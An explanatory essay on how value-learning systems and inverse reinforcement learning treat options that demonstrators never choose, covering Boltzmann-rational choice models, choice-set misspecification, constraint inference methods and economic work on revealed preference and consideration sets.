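# How a value learner should treat options that people never choose

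## The problem: options listed as possible that nobody is seen to choose

A value learner is a computer system that infers what people want and acts on what it infers. It learns mostly from behaviour, though it may also use what people say and the goals they write down for machines. Researchers took up the idea because it is very hard to write down everything someone wants from a machine, and a machine that pursues an incomplete account can do harm. But people choose only a small part of what is possible, and a machine that makes its own plans also has to consider the options they never choose.

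*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) presents 8,055 demonstrations of household chores in simulated rooms, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The demonstrations average 50 steps. Apart from moving and looking around, they contain only seven kinds of action: picking up, putting down, opening, closing, switching on, switching off and slicing. The simulator's documentation, from the Allen Institute for AI, also lists an action called BreakObject, which only a reset of the whole scene can undo. A household robot that took its model of the world from the simulator and its evidence about people from the demonstrations would find that it could break a plate but that nobody in the demonstrations does, and it would have to decide how to treat that option.

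Most readers will find the answer obvious, almost entirely because of what they already know about plates rather than what the record shows. A planning program produced the demonstrations for seven types of task that the researchers had picked, and none of those tasks required breaking anything. Irreversibility doesn't explain why breaking is absent, because the demonstrations include slicing, which can't be undone either. The record would look the same if the missing action were one that everybody would welcome, such as fixing a dripping tap.

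Recordings of real people have the same gap. Stanford (2025) ran a household robotics challenge with 10,000 demonstrations by human operators steering robots remotely. The demonstrations covered 50 activities from a collection of 1,000. For the 2026 edition, Stanford (2026) expanded this to 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, totaling 1,950 hours of recording.

### From behaviour to a reward function

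A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome or course of action a number, higher for better. Designers seldom set these numbers one by one. They describe each course of action by its features, which are measurable properties such as minutes spent, dishes put away and dishes broken, and they make the reward a weighted sum:

$$r(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

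Here $\xi$ is a course of action (a "trajectory" in the technical literature), each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is the weight on that feature. Learning the reward then means learning the weights. Features let a learner value courses of action it has never seen anyone take, since a new route through the kitchen still takes some number of minutes. The weight on broken dishes is harder to learn, because that feature is zero in every demonstration.

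A demonstration is a record of what a person did, used as evidence of what the person wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and looks for the reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for this, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. Economists have long used a similar idea, called revealed preference.

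An inferred reward function can be useful without being exactly right. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), considered tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim off against another. They showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. That is enough for a robot that only has to match its teacher in its teacher's kitchen. But recovering the reward function lets a machine compute a new plan when its surroundings change, as Ramachandran and Amir point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). To do so, the machine compares all its options, including ones no one demonstrated, so the rewards it has assigned to those options can affect what it chooses.

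Behaviour alone never fully determines those numbers. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value the state it keeps returning to, or it may be trying to reach either of the others, and its behaviour fits all three explanations. They therefore have the learner hold a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still take it as established that inverse reinforcement learning can't recover the exact reward.

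### The noisily rational chooser

To update such a distribution, the learner needs a model of how a person with given wants would choose. The usual one is the noisily rational chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks better options more often but makes mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form that covers demonstrations along with many other kinds of feedback. For demonstrations it comes to this:

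$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Given a reward function $r$ and a set of options $C$, the probability that the person chooses $c$ is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the reward of $c$. $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best reward available.

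Bayes' rule then turns a choice into a belief about the reward:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability the learner assigned to $r$ before it saw the choice. After seeing the choice, the learner assigns more probability to reward functions that made it likely and less to the others.

The sum in the denominator runs over every option in $C$, including those nobody has ever chosen. Suppose two candidate reward functions agree about everything except breaking the plate, which $r_2$ rates much higher than $r_1$ does. The person puts the plate away. The numerator is the same under both candidates, but the denominator is larger under $r_2$ because its term for breaking is larger. So $r_2$ gives the person's actual choice a lower probability, and the learner shifts its belief towards $r_1$ by Bayes' rule. The whole shift comes from the learner's assumption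 that the person could have broken the plate, though nobody broke one or mentioned doing so. If breaking is left out of $C$, the two denominators are equal, the observed choice is equally likely under both candidates, and the learner's relative confidence in them stays at its prior value.

The same thing happens without any noise. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the formula requires the chosen option to have a reward at least as high as that of every other member of $C$, so each option that nobody took adds a constraint.

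Current methods work this way. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. For a demonstration, it multiplies one such fraction per step, replacing the reward with the total reward the person could expect after taking that action and acting well afterwards. The denominator at each step sums over every action in the model, while for a comparison it has only two terms. So with demonstrations, which Baur and colleagues describe as giving "sparse coverage" of situations and actions, the learner in effect assumes that the person could choose from every action in the model.

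A learner's estimate of how bad an unchosen option is also depends heavily on its assumptions about how people make mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two models of a person who is still learning. The first assumes only that the person's average shortfall against the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best, but no method guarantees a good estimate of the rewards. In the second, the person becomes a noisily rational chooser, and the observer can estimate the rewards from how often the person takes each action, once the rewards' overall level is fixed.

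### Explicit and implicit choice sets

Jeon and colleagues distinguish two ways a learner can get the choice set $C$. The set is explicit when a robot shows someone two courses of action and asks which is better, because both parties know what the options are. When someone gives a demonstration, the set is implicit. The learner assumes that it contains every course of action the person could have demonstrated, though no one has listed them.

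Implicit sets are attractive because they yield much more information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of squares containing a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths, one of which crosses the rug, rules out the reward functions on which walking on the rug is good. The learner can't infer anything about the goal from this comparison, since both paths end there. A demonstration also rules out reward functions on which the goal is bad, because some of the alternative paths never reach it, and those on which dirtying the rug is good, because some alternatives graze its edge. These additional conclusions depend entirely on paths that nobody took. Jeon and colleagues call an implicit set "risky" because the learner doesn't observe it and may get it wrong.

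The risk presumably depends on how much the learner has to imagine. When someone switches a robot off, the options are also implicit, but there are only two, switching it off and leaving it alone, and the learner is unlikely to be mistaken about them. For a demonstration in a furnished house, the learner has to imagine many more options and will probably get some of them wrong.

Showing the options doesn't remove every doubt either. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) observes that the standard model of comparisons has "no explicit model of attention", so the model treats the answer as if the person had weighed every feature of both courses of action. The paper proposes giving each feature its own $\beta$ for each question. Setting a feature's $\beta$ to zero removes that feature from the formula, on the assumption that the person did not attend to it.

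### What is possible, what the person could choose, and what the record shows

Three sets are in play, and much of the disagreement about unchosen options comes from running them together.

- The described options are everything the designers' model of the world lists as possible.
- The human's choice set contains the options the person could in fact have taken and had in mind when choosing.
- The options actually shown are those that appear in at least one demonstration.

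A never-chosen option is a described option that appears in no demonstration. It may or may not be in the human's choice set, and the recordings don't show which. The learner gets the described options from its designers and the shown options from the recordings. It has to guess the human's choice set, and this guess, the assumed choice set, is the $C$ in the formula.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot guesses wrong about which options a person was choosing from. They warn against confusing this assumed choice set with the robot's own actions. A robot may be able to lift a full bookcase, but that is no reason to think its owner considered doing so. The robot can detect some wrong guesses. If the person does something outside the assumed choice set, the robot has seen something its model ruled out, and Freedman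 and colleagues say it should fall back on some safe default behaviour. If the assumed choice set is too large, the robot gets no such warning, because the recorded behaviour is the same whether the person can't take an option or won't.

A correct list of actions can still include some that a person can't take at a given moment. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator used for the household demonstrations, notes that an action fails if its preconditions don't hold. For example, "Open Microwave" is listed everywhere in the house but works only near the microwave.

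### Why an option may never be chosen

The person may have been able to choose the option but rejected it because something else seemed better. This explanation is built into the formula for every member of $C$.

People may never choose an option because it was out of reach. The cause can be physical, or it can be money, skill, a locked door or an assigned task. For example, a remote operator told to load the dishwasher never waters the plants. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans write that a learner that doesn't know an action was unavailable may conclude that people "highly value not taking that action", when they never had the chance to take it.

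A person may never choose an option because they haven't noticed it or lack some fact about it. A shopper can overlook the cheaper of two packets on the shelf. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking and miss that they wanted a drink. People can also not know their own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a film viewer who tries one genre after another before finding out that they like thrillers best. If the record of the viewer's choices stopped early enough, it would contain no thrillers.

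Or the option may not have existed when the demonstrations were recorded. A kitchen can get a new appliance, or a robot a new skill, after the last demonstration. Nobody in the recordings could have considered such an option, but if a designer updates the list of actions and keeps the old demonstrations, the sum will include it with all the others.

A stripped-down case brings out the difficulty. A person faces the same choice 20 times. Each time the person takes either *a* or *b*, and the two come up about equally often. The designers' model also lists *x*, which the person never takes. Think of *a* and *b* as two ordinary ways of clearing the table after dinner. Then *x* might be a way that smashes the crockery, or one that needs equipment the household doesn't own, or one that would save an hour a week and has never crossed anyone's mind. The record is the same in each case, and a value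 learner can respond to it in five ways:

- It can read *x* as rejected, on the grounds that the person passed it over 20 times and so probably likes it less than *a* or *b*.
- It can read *x* as unavailable or unnoticed, so that the 20 choices are no evidence about its value at all.
- It can treat the value of *x* as unknown and avoid it for that reason, as a cautious planner does with inverse reward design, a method that treats even a designer's written reward function as mere evidence of what the designer wants.
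- It can ask the person about *x*, and then has to judge how much weight to give an opinion about something the person has never tried.
- It can hold that *x* may be better than anything the person has managed to choose, because limits on what people can do or know may have kept them from it.

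## Reading an unchosen option as a rejected one

Someone who washes up every evening could throw the dirty plates in the bin instead. The person knows that the bin is next to the sink and that using it would take a few seconds. An observer who has watched this for a few hundred evenings can fairly conclude that the person would rather keep the plates, although nobody has ever said so.

Treating a never-chosen option as a rejected one is most justified when the person could have taken the option, knew about it, had some reason to take it, and still repeatedly did something else. Nobody could write down everything they don't want a household robot to do, but people already avoid most of those things in their own behaviour. A learner that ignores the options people pass over loses that information.

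### Choices on a budget

The oldest formal version of this argument comes from economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study consumers' preferences through purchases alone, without trying to measure satisfaction. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first.

Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and cake £2 a slice, and a shopper with £10 buys six packets and two slices. Two packets and four slices would also have cost £10, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second. Four of each would have cost £12, which the shopper couldn't pay, so the purchase is no evidence that the shopper likes that bundle less.

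Purchases can also contradict each other. The price of cake rises to £3 a slice, and the shopper, now with £14, buys two packets and four slices. The shopper could have bought the earlier bundle for £12. The shopper has now passed over each bundle in favour of the other, and no fixed tastes can explain both purchases if the shopper would always like a little more of something.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this sort, including longer chains that lead back to where they began, are the only obstacle. For a finite list of purchases, where the shopper bought bundle $x_i$ at prices $p_i$, some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function) that rises with quantity explains them all exactly when there are numbers $U_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

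$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i\, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$$

The last term measures how much more bundle $j$ would have cost on the day the shopper bought bundle $i$. If bundle $j$ would have cost no more, its utility can't be higher than bundle $i$'s. If it would have cost more, the inequality allows its utility to be higher.

Samuelson's theory lets an economist infer a preference only among bundles the buyer could afford, which the prices and the budget determine. A value learner in a kitchen has no price list, so it must assume which options the person had, and it can apply Samuelson's reasoning only as far as that assumption is right.

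### How people read each other's choices

People draw similar conclusions about one another, and the formula for a noisily rational chooser predicts those conclusions well. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. About half of the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked, or could tolerate, a particular item X. The researchers computed their own ranking from the formula and Bayes' rule, without fitting anything to the students' answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

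In the sweets version, the students ranked choosing X alone over a bag of four other sweets as the strongest evidence. They gave the lowest ranks to cards with only one bag, where the chooser had nothing to turn down. Surprise alone doesn't explain these judgments. A rule that ranked each choice by how unlikely it was, regardless of the chooser's tastes, had a correlation of only 0.74 with the students' rankings.

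In another of their experiments, 30 people judged that someone who makes the same choice several times probably likes the item more than someone who makes it once. Repeated choices would add no information if people always chose what they liked most, so the participants must have assumed that choices are somewhat noisy. Children seem to reason in a related way. *The Child as Econometrician* uses a model from economics to explain how young children work out what people like from the context of a choice as well as from those people's reactions.

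These experiments support the rejection reading less directly than they may seem to. The participants judged how much someone liked the chosen item, but never how much that person disliked the unchosen ones. Even in the researchers' own model, a choice is weaker evidence of dislike for the unchosen items than of liking for the chosen one. In a worked example, someone chooses X over A and B, and each item starts with a 40% chance of being worth 2 rather than 1. After the choice, the chance that X is worth 2 rises to 56%, while the chance for A and for B falls only to 32%, because the drop is split between them. The participants could also see every bag on offer, so they never had to guess which options the person had.

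### Twenty choices and one untouched option

The case of *a*, *b* and *x* shows how far the inference goes when one option goes untouched 20 times. Assume that the person could have taken *x* every time. Set $\beta$ to 1 and the rewards of *a* and *b* to 0, and write $v$ for the reward of *x*. The person then takes *a* with probability $1/(2+e^v)$, and *b* with the same probability. In a model without *x*, each has probability 1/2. Relative to that model, the likelihood of the 20 choices is

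$$\left(\frac{2}{2+e^{v}}\right)^{20}$$

This is also the probability that *x* never comes up in 20 choices.

| Reward of *x* ($v$) | Relative likelihood of the 20 choices |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 in 100 trillion |
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| −1 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 0.61 |
| −5 | 0.93 |

The 20 choices are strong evidence that *x* is worse than *a* and *b*. If it were equally good, the person would avoid it 20 times running in only about 3 cases out of 10,000. The choices are much weaker evidence of how bad *x* is. The likelihood keeps rising as $v$ falls, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity, but lowering $v$ from −3 to minus infinity raises the likelihood by a factor of only 1.6. From these choices alone, a learner can hardly tell whether *x* is a mild nuisance or a disaster.

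Only the prior keeps the estimate of $v$ from falling indefinitely. If the learner starts with a normal prior on $v$, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable value after the 20 choices is about −1.7. With a standard deviation of 3 it is −3.3, and with 10 it is −5.2. With the first prior, 200 choices without *x* would lower the estimate to −3.4. So when a system infers that people strongly dislike something they have never done, much of the strength of that dislike may come from the standard deviation its designers picked before seeing any behaviour.

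The estimate of $v$ also depends on how reliable the learner assumes the person is. The choices constrain only the product $\beta v$, so if the person is twice as reliable as the learner believes, a $v$ half as far below zero fits the choices equally well. The calculation also assumes that *x* was on offer.

### From a low reward to a prohibition

When the estimated reward of an unchosen option goes to minus infinity, one response is to accept the estimate. A noisily rational chooser never takes an option with a reward of minus infinity, so the option is in effect forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into a method. The learner starts with a reward function for the task, such as one for reaching a destination quickly, and infers the prohibitions that best explain why people don't pursue that reward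 in the most direct way.

The method starts from a nominal model, which describes the environment and the task but leaves out the prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general driving model that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. They call both limits constraints, so a constraint the method finds could be a rule or a physical limit.

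The nominal model applies the formula for a noisily rational chooser to whole paths, with $\beta$ left at 1. Write $R(\xi)$ for the total reward of a path $\xi$ and $Z$ for the sum in the denominator. A set of prohibitions $C$ deletes some paths and leaves a smaller sum, $Z(C)$. If none of the $N$ demonstrations breaks a prohibition, their likelihood is

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}$$

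and if any of them does, it is zero. The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(C)$. It therefore looks for the prohibition that removes the most behaviour that the nominal model predicts and nobody showed.

If $v$ is now the reward that the nominal model gives *x*, forbidding *x* multiplies the likelihood of the 20 choices by the inverse of the figure in the table. At $v = 2$, the prohibition makes the choices about 27 trillion times more likely. At $v = -3$, it makes them only 1.6 times more likely, because the nominal model already gives *x* a low probability of being chosen.

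Forbidding an unseen action never makes the demonstrations less likely, and Scobee and Sastry warn about where this leads. If the learner can combine prohibitions freely, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that the demonstrations don't contain. Designers could avoid this by giving the learner a library of plausible prohibitions to pick from. They could also penalise larger sets of prohibitions, though the number of combinations to check grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry chose to add prohibitions one at a time:

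1. List the simplest prohibitions, each of which rules out a single state, a single action or a single feature, and discard any that a demonstration breaks.
2. For each one that is left, work out what share of the paths predicted by the current model would break it at least once.
3. Add the prohibition with the largest share and update the predictions.
4. Stop when the next addition would improve the fit by no more than a preset threshold.

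This greedy search can miss the best combination, but two prohibitions found this way remove at least 75% as much predicted behaviour as the best pair would. Larger sets remove at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the observed one. For the 20 choices, forbidding *x* reduces the divergence by $\ln((2+e^v)/2)$. With the threshold of 0.1 used in their main tests, the algorithm would forbid *x* only if the nominal model gave it a reward above about −1.6. The divergence depends on the proportions in the data and not on the amount, so small samples can mislead the algorithm. After a single choice of *a*, the same rule would forbid *b*, even though the person goes on to choose *b* about half the time.

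### What the search finds and what it wrongly forbids

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated walkers crossing a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The walkers could move diagonally and preferred short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found prohibitions on a feature, on an action and on states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Walkers heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. The method flags an unseen action only if people would be likely to take it under the nominal model.

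False prohibitions became more common when the researchers lowered the threshold or used fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed paths closely even when many of its prohibitions were false. A close match to past behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the prohibitions are real.

The researchers then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned a reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room, but also forbade three squares of clear floor. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the prohibitions it had found already made those squares unlikely destinations. With a lower threshold, it would have marked them too, but it might also have forbidden more clear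 floor.

This test was favourable because the researchers knew how people walk when nothing is in the way, so they had good reason to expect people to take the route that nobody took. The reward function for a whole household would be much less certain. The method also requires every demonstration to obey a prohibition perfectly. If one person accidentally breaks a plate, the method rules out "never break a plate" as a candidate.

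*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more realistic settings. They trained a neural network to label any combination of situation and action as allowed or forbidden, so the learner can handle continuous movement and doesn't need to know in advance how the environment works. They penalise the network for forbidding more than it needs to. In their example, a robot can cross either of two bridges, and there is a lion on the lower one. The lion isn't in the simulator where the robot trains, so the lower bridge looks like the better route, and only the expert's detour over the upper bridge suggests that something is wrong with the lower one.

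A person might also pass over an option as a matter of taste, but if people with different tastes all avoid it, a shared prohibition is a better explanation. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers that like grass and walkers that like rocks, none of which ever step in water. Their algorithm correctly forbade the water, but it also forbade some ordinary tiles that neither kind had happened to visit. Over 50 runs, an average of 87% of the tiles it forbade were really off limits, barely more than the 86% when it assumed all the walkers had the same tastes.

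Some methods apply the presumption to unfamiliar behaviour in general. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains an agent to give actions in undemonstrated situations lower estimated values, on average, than demonstrated behaviour. An improvement that nobody has demonstrated would therefore start with a lowered value estimate, just as a hazard would.

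### Higher-reward behaviour that nobody chose

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method called Counterfactual KKT. It needs only demonstrations that obey the constraints, so a robot doesn't have to break them for the learner to find out where they are. It assumes that the learner knows the task's reward and that the demonstrators do as well as the constraints allow.

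The learner uses the demonstrations to build a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, makes 64 randomly altered versions of the actions, and simulates each one. It scores each version by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come, so that an altered version gets little credit for a quick gain that leaves the robot badly placed. If an altered version scores higher than the demonstrated one, the learner treats that as evidence of a prohibition.

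Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the demonstrator is optimal and the simulation and estimates are exact. If the better version broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it, carried on as well as possible afterwards and earned more in total. An optimal demonstrator would have done that, so the better version must break a constraint somewhere.

Samuelson took the budget as known and inferred the shopper's tastes. Zhang and colleagues, like Scobee and Sastry, do the reverse, inferring the budget from known tastes. An economist who knew a shopper's tastes and saw a better bundle left on the shelf would conclude that it cost too much. But a learner that knows neither the person's reward function nor their choice set can't infer both from the same choices without further assumptions, because either a low reward or a prohibition could explain why the person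 never chose *x*.

The method also uses the demonstrations, through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions from optimisation theory. At the best point that a constraint allows, either the constraint has no effect or any small step that would increase the reward would violate it. The places where demonstrators stop short of an easy gain in reward therefore show roughly where the constraint's boundary lies.

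Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated walking, running and hopping robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from 200,000 steps of behaviour that may break the limits. Robots trained with the new method broke the limits 35% to 97% less often. On every task, at least 92% of the altered versions the learner selected actually broke a limit. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions inferred by the new method overlapped with the real ones by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE.

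Training on the altered versions alone brought back the old problem of forbidding everything. The learner rejected every step in a separate set of recorded behaviour, although 26% to 77% of those steps, depending on the task, were within the limits. Three of the robots broke few limits or none, mainly because they made hardly any progress. Adding the KKT conditions corrected most of this, but the full method was still stricter than the real limits on all five tasks. For the hopping robot, it accepted 24% of the steps, although 45% were allowed.

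The results also depend on knowing the reward. When the researchers replaced it with a neural network trained to predict it, one running robot broke its limit on about 134 steps in every thousand, up from about 54. Training the network to match the slope of the reward as well lowered this to 51, but that training used the slopes of the true reward function, which a value learner doesn't have.

### An unbroken vase

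A learner may not even need to see anyone choose. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a home where people have been living reflects what they want. In their example, a robot gets a single snapshot of a room and is told to go to a purple door. A vase that the instruction doesn't mention stands in the way.

For each candidate reward function, with weights $\theta$, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the snapshot $s_0$:

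$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

If Alice, who lives there, didn't mind breaking vases, she might well have knocked this one over on her way across the room. An intact vase is more likely if she does mind, so the robot gives broken vases a negative weight and walks around the vase. It can infer positive goals in the same way. When it sees a basket of apples near some apple trees, it concludes that Alice wants apples picked, and it picks more. It also makes some spurious inferences, such as a slight liking for carpets, because Alice's likely routes usually cross them.

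The robot knows how the environment works and has already been told to keep track of broken vases. Even so, it fails in another room, where the vase is far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. Alice wouldn't have broken this vase however little she cared about it, so the robot gives breakage a weight close to zero and walks straight through it. Two cruder rules, one that penalises any change to the room and one that penalises making any situation unreachable, save the vase. The failure arises when the robot knows where Alice started. If it treats every starting place as equally likely, some of her possible routes run into the vase, so its survival is again evidence that she cares about it.

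The grid algorithm missed the diagonal move for the same reason, but that mistake was harmless. Designers can sometimes fix the problem by creating a situation where the option would be tempting. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses new start and goal points for demonstrators so that their routes reduce the learner's uncertainty about the constraints. Similarly, a designer could ask Alice to fetch something from the far side of the vase and see whether she walks around it.

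## Reading an unchosen option as unavailable or unnoticed

People can reject an option only if it is available to them and they notice it. When designers model a kitchen for a value learner, they list everything that a tireless cook with perfect knowledge and steady hands could do there. The cook in the recordings the learner watches has twenty minutes, ordinary hands and a few habits. If the learner assumes this cook was choosing from the designers' whole list, it will treat everything the cook couldn't manage or never thought of as something the cook rejected.

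Freedman and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Watching more trips won't help if the shopper keeps missing the cheap pack, because each trip gives the robot the same misleading evidence.

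Steinhardt and Evans, who gave the example of the closed café, describe other behaviour that is just as easy to misread. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge and make no slips can only conclude that the person wants the side effects. It might also conclude that a person who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. Steinhardt and Evans add that training a model to predict people's actions doesn't prevent this, because the model can predict well and still be wrong about the values behind the actions.

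Reward learning methods still routinely make this assumption. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) name it as a limitation of learning rewards from demonstrations, since the standard model needs complete information about the menu of choices. When the demonstrations are written answers to questions, the menu is every possible answer. The learner then treats an expert who wrote one good answer as having passed over all the others, including better ones the expert never thought of. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

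### How few options people consider

People seem to consider only a handful of options at a time. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In one, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything moist, chewy or with seeds in it. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had come to mind, typically two to four, including any they had dismissed at once.

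Participants rated 66% of the dishes that came to mind above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% above the midpoint for suitability that evening. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. To explain this, Morris and colleagues propose that people keep a rough average of how well each option has turned out before, use it to call up a few candidates, and think carefully only about those. This was a good use of limited time in their simulations with 1,000 possible actions, where considering between 2 and 12 options gave the best results unless past value was a perfect guide to the present case.

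So the options people overlook aren't a random sample. An untried option has no past successes to bring it to mind, and an option that is good only in unusual circumstances has few, so people will tend to miss both even when they would be excellent. With familiar options, though, being overlooked can be a sign of low value, because by the same finding something that has always turned out badly will also fail to come to mind. Most people washing up probably never consider throwing the plates in the bin, which is some evidence that they would dislike doing it.

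### What choices reveal when attention is hidden

Economists and marketing researchers call the options a person actually weighs up the consideration set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, worked out what choices can reveal when an observer can't see this set. With no restriction on attention, choices reveal nothing about preferences, since an observer can always say that the person ignored everything except what they chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one condition. If $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of options the person considers when $S$ is on offer, then

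$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

When a shopper doesn't know that a product exists, or someone reads only the first page of search results, removing an option they weren't considering doesn't change what they consider.

Under this condition, if removing an unchosen option changes a person's choice, the person must have considered that option and preferred their original choice to it.

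Masatlioglu and colleagues show how much difference this makes with a supermarket that has two aisles and four products, here called granola, cornflakes, oats and muesli. The shopper likes them in that order but only visits the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts muesli and oats there when it has them. Cornflakes and muesli come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is room after the shop has placed everything else. With all four in stock, the shopper buys oats. When the muesli runs out, cornflakes move to the first aisle and the shopper buys them instead. When the oats run out too, granola takes their place and the shopper buys granola.

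This shopper never buys cornflakes while the shop has muesli, and buys muesli when those are the only two products left. A welfare criterion proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would rank muesli above cornflakes for this shopper, who actually prefers cornflakes. The removal test gives the correct ranking. Removing muesli changed the purchase from oats to cornflakes, so the shopper prefers oats to muesli. Removing oats changed it from cornflakes to granola, so the shopper prefers cornflakes to oats, and therefore to muesli.

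The test works only when a choice changes. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can't tell whether they weigh everything on offer or notice only the option they pick. The 20 choices between *a* and *b* are even less informative, because *x* was on the designers' list every time. A designer could instead remove *x* and watch whether the person's choices change. A change would suggest that the person had been considering *x*. If nothing changed, they might have been ignoring *x* or might have ranked it last.

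Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, get further by assuming more. In their model, the person notices each option $a$ with a fixed probability $\gamma(a)$, whatever else is on offer, and then takes the best option they noticed. The probability of choosing $a$ from a menu $A$ is the probability of noticing $a$ and missing everything better:

$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} (1 - \gamma(b))$$

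Here $b \succ a$ means that the person prefers $b$ to $a$. A person who notices nothing walks away. An observer who sees choices from enough different menus can work out both the preferences and the attention. Removing a worse option doesn't affect how often the person picks $a$, while removing a better one makes them pick it more often. The observer can calculate $\gamma(a)$ from how often the person walks away from different pairs. Suppose someone walks away from *a* and *b* 30% of the time, from *a* and *c* 40% of the time, and from *b* and *c* 48% of the time. Then

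$$\gamma(a) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.48}} = 0.5$$

Household recordings seldom contain this kind of variation. Manzini and Mariotti's model also relies heavily on the attention probabilities being fixed. They show that if attention can depend on the menu without restriction, the model fits every possible pattern of choices.

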